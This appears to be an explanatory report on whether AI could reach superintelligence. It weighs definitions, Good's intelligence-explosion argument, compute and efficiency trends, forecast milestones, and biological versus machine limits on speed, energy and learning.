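# Could AI progress lead to superintelligence? How to judge the limits, the pace and the chance of a sudden jump

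## What is claimed and how to break it into questions that can be tested

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that would greatly outperform the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. Calculators and chess programs each beat every human at one task, but a superintelligence would need that kind of lead in nearly all fields, including research, planning, negotiation and writing. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to such a machine, and several of them expected the final progress towards it to be fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and discusses what would come after it.

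### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social ability and wisdom among those fields as well as creative work in science. It could run on any material and need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

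Other definitions are more demanding. Genewein and colleagues have in mind a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A machine could beat every individual physicist, and so pass Bostrom's test in physics, while still doing less physics than all physicists together. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group, compares the machine with individuals and tries to quantify "much smarter". It requires the gap between the machine and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

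In his 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, reproduces his wording.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours.

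A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. Bostrom imagined a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. This form suits work that can be split into parts, but not all work can be. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group summary of the chapter, points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. One reader of the summary disputed the arithmetic about geniuses, arguing that the world doesn't have a thousand Mozarts even though it has perhaps a thousand times as many composers as it had in the eighteenth century.

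A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter, as humans are compared with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees could not draft a contract, however many worked on it or however long they had, because they lack the brain structures for complex language. Quality is the hardest form to reason about because nobody has encountered a mind above the human range. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to build the other two, so quality superintelligence may not need to come first.

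### Good's argument

The claim that machines would go quickly past the human level has a standard source. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote as a statistician with an interest in how brains work. The argument takes only a few lines, which organism.earth's page of Good quotations reproduces. Its steps are these:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
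2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good made step 5 conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo restores this condition.

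The first three steps are nearly true by definition. They are also conditional, because defining a machine gives no reason to think anyone can build it. The argument depends mostly on step 4, where Good goes from "could design a better machine" to "explosion" without asking how much harder each improvement is than the one before. His premises allow the process to slow down or speed up, depending on how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and each new machine does research twice as fast as its predecessor. If each further improvement needs three times as much work as the last, the next two redesigns take 18 and 27 months, and the process slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as much work, they take 9 months and just under 7, and the process speeds up.

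*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection with a formal model. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. In the model, this need not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if an input such as computing power runs short. Whether either condition holds in real AI research has to be measured, and a later calculation addresses this question.

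Good also thought someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He was closer on the design, expecting "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's models. The missed date is a reason to distrust predicted dates, but it isn't evidence for or against step 4.

### Possibility, pace and continuity

People who argue about superintelligence are often answering different questions. The three questions are whether it is possible, how quickly it would come, and whether it would come in a jump, meaning a single advance far above the earlier trend.

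In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) answered these questions with quite different degrees of confidence. He wrote that machines could in principle process information at least as efficiently as nervous systems do. On timing, he declined to choose between a couple of decades, many decades and centuries. He expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence (the takeoff) to be much quicker than reaching human level, so the question "how quickly" covers two separate periods. He allowed that the transition might be abrupt or gradual.

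People confuse pace and continuity more than any other pair. Invented numbers for a yearly score of AI ability help show the difference.

| Year | Steady doubling | Slow growth with one jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 |
| 2 | 400 | 121 |
| 3 | 800 | 133 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 345 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 380 |

The doubling score reaches 32 times its starting value after five years, and each year's growth could have been predicted from the earlier trend. The other score grows by 10% a year, except in year 4, when one advance raises it from 133 to 345. At 10% a year that gain would have taken ten years, so the advance is a ten-year discontinuity. Yet at the end of the five years, the score with the jump is only about an eighth as high as the doubling score.

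Continuous progress can even be explosive. Suppose a score starts at 100 and doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with the interval halving each time. It reaches 200 after 12 months, 800 after 21 and 3,200 after just over 23, and on paper it passes every finite number before 24 months are up. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They add that in real, finite systems, frictions usually bend such a curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity. Sparse measurements can also make a smooth rise look like a jump. Somebody who checked this score only at 200 and again at 3,200 would record a sixteenfold leap, though the score passed through every value in between.

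### Training, compute and efficiency

A modern AI model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. They start out random, so the model's output is gibberish. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model gives a probability to every word or word-fragment that might come next. The computer compares those probabilities with what actually came next, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight in that direction. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

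Backpropagation is the method for working out the nudges. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it worked fine for networks of up to a few thousand artificial neurons but scaled badly. It has since scaled to networks many orders of magnitude larger.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a method that reaches the same level with a third of the operations is three times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 each year. This is a narrow measure, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because predicting text is not the same as doing useful work,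 and because some improvements help only in larger models.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that uses four times the operations, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithmic efficiency, which would raise the product to 22.5. Over three years, growth of 10 times a year gives a 1,000-fold increase and growth of 22.5 times a year gives about 11,000-fold, so a modest disagreement about one factor leads to a large disagreement about the total.

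Effective compute is still an input, and nobody has settled how it converts into ability. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, a tenfold rise every year produces only steady, linear progress.

### Milestones that forecasts refer to

Forecasts in late 2026 often refer to two events defined by the AI Futures Project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the first, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

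SAR concerns a single occupation, so a system could meet the definition and still be a mediocre lawyer. TED-AI covers nearly all mental work, but a system would need only a narrow lead over the experts to qualify, so it could still fall short of superintelligence on Bostrom's definition. In practice, writers use these terms more loosely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) applies "superintelligence" to both SAR and TED-AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, while many other writers use it to mean a machine about as good as a skilled human.

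Forecast dates can vary widely depending on which event is being forecast. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR to arrive in 2027 but, in forecasts made on the same day, give TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If those two forecasts came from different people, the gap would look like a disagreement. Mowshowitz clearly does disagree with Lifland and colleagues, because he forecasts the same event and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, so a government-ordered pause would not make their forecast wrong.

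### What AI can do in December 2026

The best models now work as agents that take a goal, write and run code, and continue for hours without help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, find that public models are improving rapidly at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues mention that models translated a 500,000-line program from one language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Models have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. They are weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful; models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical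 arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the gap, since it works best where a computer can check the answer. Public models therefore fall short of TED-AI, because they are better than most experts at some tasks but worse at others.

### The order of the checks

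The first question is whether superintelligence is possible, because a firm "no" would make the other questions pointless. A "no" to a later question would rule out less. For example, even if AI research doesn't accelerate by itself, superintelligence could still arrive later through more chips and more researchers.

| Check | Question it bears on | Result that would count for | Result that would count against |
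| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on brains | Possibility | Skull size, slow nerve signals and the like do not bind machines | Machines run into equally tight limits of their own |
| Room above the human level | Possibility | Machines go well past the best humans in many fields | Performance levels off near the best humans, field after field |
| Speed of improvement | Pace | Separate measures all rise fast, including on work that is hard to score | Gains stay within tasks that a computer can check |
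| Arguments for an abrupt or a gradual rise | Continuity | A good reason to expect one missing ingredient to unlock a great deal at once | Weaker versions of each ability reliably come first |
| Jumps in the record | Continuity | Single advances worth many years of earlier progress | New models land close to the existing trend |
| Feedback from automated research | Pace | Better AI speeds up research by more than new ideas get harder to find | Progress fades unless people keep adding chips or staff |
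| Speed-up of AI research so far | Pace | Whole laboratories advance faster, and AI is the cause | Staff feel faster while overall progress keeps its old rate |
| Scored forecasts | Pace | Dated predictions of named milestones come true on time or early | The dates keep slipping |

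## Checking whether biology limits brains in ways that do not bind machines

The argument that machines could pass the human level often begins with the brain's handicaps. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, describes the human level as a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" that owes its position to things like slow neurons and the width of the birth canal. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

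1. Biology holds brains back in specific ways.
2. Machines do not share those handicaps.
3. A machine can therefore outdo a brain wherever one of the handicaps matters.
4. Machines can therefore become far more intelligent than people.

The first two steps can be checked with numbers from anatomy and engineering. The last two are harder to check because removing a handicap may help much less than its size suggests.

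### Slow cells and slow fibres

Brain cells, or neurons, communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, which travel along fibres called axons. An axon ends in synapses, junctions where an arriving spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. In a passage from his 2014 book, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom put a neuron's peak rate at about 200 spikes a second and a microprocessor's at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. A brain can therefore carry out only about a hundred steps in sequence each second, so it has to do an enormous number of things at once. Neurons ordinarily fire well below their peak rate. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, cites an estimate that axons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, can sustain an average of only about 7 spikes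 a second.

Axons also carry signals slowly. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, measured long-distance fibres from three human brains under an electron microscope. The widths ranged from 0.16 to 9 thousandths of a millimetre, and the average in most samples was below one thousandth. Desai-Chowdhry, Brummer and Savage (2022), in *How axon and dendrite branching are guided*, explain that signal speed rises in proportion to width in fibres with an insulating myelin sheath, but only with the square root of width in bare fibres. The thickest human fibres can probably carry a signal at about 30 metres a second, and bare ones carry it at less than 1. Over 15 cm, about the maximum length of these fibres, a signal takes 5 milliseconds at the higher speed and more than 150 at the lower.

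Thickening every axon wouldn't fix this slowness. Doubling the width doubles the speed but quadruples the cross-section, and the extra bulk pushes the neurons further apart. Liewald and colleagues cite a calculation that a human brain with delays as short as a small animal's would be impossibly large. Karbowski's *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) describes the whole cortex as a set of compromises like this. Some of the slowness may be useful. If delays vary between fibres, signals that set out at different times can reach a neuron together, so the neuron can respond to patterns that last a few hundred milliseconds. Liewald and colleagues mention telling a spoken "b" from a "p" as a possible example.

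### Hofman's cap on brain size

Adding more parts to a brain could make up for slow ones, but the number of connections can grow much faster than the number of parts. If each of U units connects to every other, there are U(U − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred. Brains limit this growth because each neuron connects directly to a smaller fraction of the others as the brain gets larger. Even so, wiring takes up a growing share of the brain. White matter, which consists of long-distance axons, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. Hofman projects that it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human volume.

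Hofman argues that the design therefore has a maximum. He fitted curves to the sizes of brain parts in monkeys, apes and humans, and extended them to larger, hypothetical brains. On the extended curves, the parts beneath the cortex reach their greatest size at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times that of today's human brain. Beyond that, the cortex and its wiring crowd them out, and at about 8,750 cubic centimetres nothing else would be left. Hofman takes 3,500 as the size at which processing power peaks, and places modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum. He also cites a 1995 model by Cochrane and colleagues, in which the human brain is 20–30% below the best that neurons could achieve and the optimum is at about twice the present volume.

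Taken literally, Hofman's figure leaves room for a 50% improvement and the older one for 25–43%. Neither deserves much weight as a measure of intelligence. Nobody has tested a 3,500-cubic-centimetre primate brain. Hofman infers its processing power from the space left for the parts under the cortex, and his curves assume that the layout never changes. Sperm whales have brains of about 10 kg, according to Karbowski, so brain tissue can work at that scale outside primates. Hofman gives a good reason to think that primates could not have kept getting more intelligent just by growing bigger brains. His limit comes from packing slow nerve fibres into a small space. Chips have wiring problems too, but engineers can discard a layout and design a new one.

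### Energy, birth and lifespan

Bigger brains also use more energy. In *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, Karbowski (2007) collected measurements of oxygen and glucose use in mammals and found that the brain's total energy use rises with its volume to the power of 0.86. For the cortex alone the exponent is about 0.85, so a cortex with ten times the volume uses about seven times the energy. Neurons are more thinly spread in larger brains, and with that tenfold increase the energy per neuron rises by 12–48%, while the energy per synapse falls by about 29%. Karbowski infers that in larger brains neurons probably fire less often, or their signals more often fail to cross the synapse.

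This means a large brain uses a lot of energy and has rather inactive parts, but it doesn't set a firm limit near the present size. Hofman cites an analysis in which heat and energy supply would not limit the human brain until it was at least ten times as large. He also doubts that the birth canal is a firm limit. Much of human development happens after birth, so he thinks adult brains could grow larger without radical changes in the womb. If he is right, one of the two examples in *Plenty of Room Above Us* is a poor one.

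Signal speed still limits the size of a biological brain far more than that of an electronic system. Bostrom calculated how large each could be if a signal had to travel between any two of its parts and back in under 10 milliseconds. The brain would have to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, whereas the electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

People tire after a few hours of work and decline after some decades, and their skills are lost when they die. Hardware wears out too, but its owners can move a trained model to a new machine.

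Developers can also copy a trained AI model, which may be its most important difference from a brain. Training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first. A trained model is a file, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second can copy a one-terabyte file in 80 seconds. Bostrom imagined a billion copies pooling their new knowledge once an hour. He added that they would need a common format for their memories, so merging what different copies know is harder than making the copies. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand independent experts.

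### Selection for offspring

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants. Intelligence can help, but a large brain needs a lot of food and a long childhood. A gene variant that sharpened abstract reasoning but delayed the first child by two years could easily die out. Hofman sees this trade-off in primates, whose larger brains came with slower growth and reproduction.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) add that human ancestors lived in surroundings that changed slowly enough for slow thinking to suffice. They also suggest that human thought reuses a design that first evolved to steer simple sea creatures towards food. An animal can be in only one place and make only one movement at a time, which might explain why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and the circuitry behind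 the restriction is unknown.

All this is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the highest possible, but it doesn't show how much higher intelligence could go. A design that nobody optimised for thinking may still be close to the best its materials allow, which is roughly what Hofman believes about neurons.

### From shorter delays to faster thought

A signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 cm of brain. Light in glass fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second, so it crosses a 200-metre data hall in about 1 microsecond. The light covers 2,000 times the distance in a ten-thousandth of the time.

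*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a different argument but also concludes that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a brain. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Allowing 1,000 consecutive transistor steps for every spike still leaves a 10,000-fold gap. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this as a claim about what is physically possible, and as such it is plausible, but it assumes a machine in which every neuron has its own circuits, all working at once.

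Today's AI chips use each circuit for many of a model's weights in turn. An engineer commenting on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a blog post written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, counts about 560,000 multipliers on that chip. For a model with 175 billion weights, each multiplier must process about 310,000 weights, one after another, for every word fragment the model writes. At 1.755 billion cycles a second, the chip could produce at most a few thousand fragments a second, even if the weights arrived from memory without delay.

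They don't, and the post calculates how this affects speed. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation in these models, takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 of these multiplications in sequence, because each layer works on the results of the one before. At 100 microseconds each, that makes 20 milliseconds per fragment, or 50 fragments a second, and companies at the time weren't serving large models much faster. One commenter converts this to about 20 words a second, compared with two for the fast typist in Zheng and Meister's example.

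| What is compared | Person | Machine | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching speed | 200 spikes a second | 2 billion cycles a second | 10,000,000 |
| Time to cross the system | 10 milliseconds | 1 microsecond | 10,000 |
| Writing speed | 2 words a second | about 20 words a second | 10 |

The last row dates from the A100 and H100, and newer chips and smaller models can do better. But they would need another thousandfold gain to write 10,000 times as fast as the typist. Writing speed also differs from thinking speed, because many models write out long reasoning before they answer. A model that writes ten times as fast but needs ten times as many words takes just as long to answer. Machines can even be slower than people at the same standard of work. According to another comment, chess programs on home computers in 1997 could match the best humans only with vastly more time.

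The engineer in the comments thinks special hardware could close the gap. He estimates that a machine with a separate multiplier for every weight could run about a million times as fast as a brain, using about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Someone replied that a single chip big enough for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres, and that the speed of light would limit its clock to roughly 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer would instead spread the work over thousands of smaller chips. He concedes that nobody has a commercial reason to build such a machine, since slower, shared hardware earns more per chip. Speed-ups this large are not obviously impossible, but no one has shown them in a working system. A mind that ran that fast would also still have to wait for laboratory experiments and deliveries.

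### How much computing a brain does

Speed leaves out how much work gets done at each step. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough for a computer to do anything a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith relied most on a method that counts the signals passing between cells, and explains it in a shorter article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020):

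- A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach a synapse every second.
- Reproducing the effect of one such spike takes perhaps 1 to 100 operations.
- The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough computing power to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

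The other methods are shakier. One starts with a piece of the nervous system that computers can partly imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Scaling up an early retina estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, while newer neural-network models of the retina give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Estimates based on the same thin layer of cells therefore span eight powers of ten. Carlsmith also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound, and briefly considered how much information the brain moves around internally. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers on this internal communication, using a benchmark of how fast a computer passes information between its parts. It puts the brain at up to ten times the performance of the supercomputers of its day.

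The main range could be too low or too high. If single neurons do complicated calculations, the requirement could rise to about 10²¹. But evolution had to build the brain with a small genome, little energy and unreliable parts, and could never redesign it from scratch, so a better design might need fewer operations. Carlsmith finds the case for lower numbers stronger, but warns that the experts who agreed to talk may already have leaned that way. The estimate also ignores memory. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

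An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, but having one does not give you a human-level mind. Either the estimate is too low or computing speed is not the main obstacle. The second explanation is more plausible, because someone still has to create the software, and training a model takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needed about a billion times as many operations to train as to classify one picture. Some forecasters still use the brain's computing power as a starting point for estimating when AI will reach human level.

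### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measured how much information a person's behaviour carries in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A typist who writes 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Most of their other examples give similar rates. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds and takes in 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. Another who memorises a shuffled pack of cards takes in about 18 bits a second. The senses gather around a billion bits a second, and nobody knows why so little of this reaches behaviour.

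The number is less precise than it sounds. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give 39 for speech and 28–45 for reading. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, found 3–4 bits a second for selecting and prioritising information. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, object that earlier claims of a constant rate came from simple choice tasks. In their own tracking task, the rate rose with difficulty.

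Another objection is that most of what a nervous system does is unconscious. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that processes like walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with an interest in the answer, calculates that describing posture alone takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints that can each take ten positions, ten times a second. This calculation treats every position as equally likely and independent of the last, which is not how bodies move. Zheng and Meister avoided this mistake when they counted one bit per letter. The true figure for posture must be lower, though it could still be well above 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that existing estimates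 all come from people using their natural bodies and fixed task interfaces, so they may not hold for other arrangements.

By the typist's formula, a model that writes 20 words a second produces about 100 bits a second. This doesn't make it ten times as intelligent as a person, because the formula doesn't measure how much thought went into an answer. A mathematician who works for a month and reports that a conjecture is false has delivered one bit. The finding matters more for learning. At 10 bits a second, nonstop for 100 years, a person would take in less than 4 gigabytes. It also matters that people have only one such channel. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would shrink if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second. A company can already run thousands of copies of a model side by side, which is a better-established advantage than very fast thought.

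### The limits that machines do have

Running copies takes chips and electricity. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while an H100 chip uses 700 watts to do a similar amount of arithmetic. Suppose one running copy of a capable model occupies eight of these chips. A million copies would then need eight million chips and 5.6 gigawatts before cooling, while a million human brains need 20 megawatts. Chips can serve many requests at once, which reduces the hardware and electricity needed per task, but the number of useful copies still depends on chip factories and power stations.

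Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat. Cooling systems have to remove it, so engineers can't pack chips as tightly as they would like, and signals take longer to travel between them. A signal that crosses the data hall in 1 microsecond is very fast by a brain's standards, but a 2-gigahertz processor goes through 2,000 cycles in that time. Memory also causes delays inside the chip. On an A100, the arithmetic units wait about 30 cycles for data from the nearest memory and 200–350 cycles for data from the next nearest.

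Any device that erases information must give off a minimum amount of heat, a physical rule known as Landauer's limit. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013) apply it to neurons in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a measurement in blowflies, whose visual neurons use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, some 17 million times the minimum. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, and an operation involves many bits. Both are so far above the minimum that machines will run short of money, chips or power long before they reach this limit.

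People compare best with machines in how little data they need to learn. By the age of 20, a person has heard or read between 30 million and 400 million words. Xie and Alanwar note that a large language model is trained on 1,000 to 100,000 times as many. The Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games, while someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would finish about 110,000. The comparison is a little unfair to machines, because people also learn from their senses and start with what evolution wrote into the genome. However, Zheng and Meister calculate that the whole genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. People do seem to learn more from each example. In fields where examples are scarce, or where each one requires a slow experiment, a machine that needs thousands of times as many will struggle even if it has plenty of computing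 power.

### Which steps hold

Biology limits brains, and most of those limits don't apply to machines, although the birth canal is a doubtful example and machines need far more power and data. Machines already use their advantages in size, lifespan and copying. The case for a speed advantage is much weaker. Signals and switches are thousands or millions of times faster in machines, but in this report's last count, machines produced words only about ten times faster.

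The comparison with brains removes one reason to expect machines to stop at the human level, since most of the limits that shaped human intelligence do not apply to them. It does not show that machines will become far more intelligent than people. More chips and more copies supply more of whatever ability the software already has. A million copies of an average physicist, running day and night, would do a great deal of physics, but at an average level. They might also find ways to improve themselves, but we cannot tell from the limits on brains whether they would.

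## Checking whether there is room for intelligence above the human level

Most of the limits on brains don't apply to machines, but that would matter little if human thinking were already close to the best possible, or if better thinking soon ran into obstacles that no amount of thought could remove. Sceptics have argued for both possibilities, and games and mathematics now provide enough evidence to test most of their arguments.

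### Deutsch's universality objection

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no machine could be qualitatively more intelligent than a person. He starts from a basic result in computer science, that any general-purpose computer can run any program another can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way when it comes to explanations, so a person can in principle understand whatever there is to understand. If so, a machine could beat people only on speed and memory, and people can add to both with notebooks and computers.

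A person could in principle run an AI program by hand, but it would take an enormous amount of time. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* considers someone doing this, like the man in John Searle's thought experiment who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following written rules. The page estimates that the person would be about a quadrillion times slower than the machine, so one second of the machine's work would take some 32 million years. The person also wouldn't need to understand the work. A chess beginner who worked through a chess engine's program on paper would make brilliant moves, but would still play like a beginner without the paper.

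Universality also allows programs on the same hardware to differ hugely in efficiency. A crude program that sorts a million names by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 19 million, so the crude program makes about 26,000 times as many. Merge sort is almost as good as possible, because mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing names can guarantee fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons.

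Foresight Institute argues that intelligence must have a limit of this kind. If better software could raise the intelligence obtained from each operation forever, the man with the rulebook could eventually answer in real time, which is plainly impossible. This argument seems right, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Nobody knows whether a human brain doing physics is more like merge sort or the crude program.

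Deutsch's claim about understanding has held up better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that the players' decisions improved after superhuman Go programs appeared, so people can learn from a machine that outplays them. But superintelligence is defined as performing better than humans, and a machine that only thought much faster could meet that definition. Superintelligence would therefore still be possible even if Deutsch is entirely right.

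### Chollet's objection from body, culture and situation

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a different objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence always fits a particular body and way of life. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never develop most human abilities. On this view, most of a person's intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve much. He added that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, which many mediocre scientists share.

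The comparison of IQs is weak evidence because it covers a narrow range of human brains and one test score is a poor measure of a physicist's ability. The octopus shows that no mind suits every possible environment, but a superintelligence would only have to outperform people in the fields people work in.

Chollet's argument about culture is stronger. Language models have absorbed a great deal of culture from text, which meets part of this objection, and agents that run code and search the internet also have some of the tools. But they lack what people never write down, such as how a nurse notices that a patient is getting worse. Mathematics can't test this part of the objection because doing it requires almost no body and nearly all of its culture is written down. We can therefore infer little from impressive theorems about whether a machine could run a hospital ward.

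### Chaos, hard problems and slow experiments

Some limits apply to any thinker. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by about 20 days (ten doublings), and a millionfold improvement extends it by only about 40.

Computational hardness works in a similar way. If a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine that is a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time. Experiments also limit the pace, since a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever its designers are. If a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its pace.

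These limits are real, but they restrict a machine less than they first appear to. Someone who can't predict next month's weather can still build a good roof, and steering a system often takes only short-term predictions, made repeatedly. Proofs that a problem is computationally hard usually concern the worst case, and practical cases can be far easier. For example, in 2006 Applegate, Bixby and colleagues found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points, although checking every route would have been infeasible. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. A team that picks the right drug candidate first avoids the failed trials that a less able team would have run.

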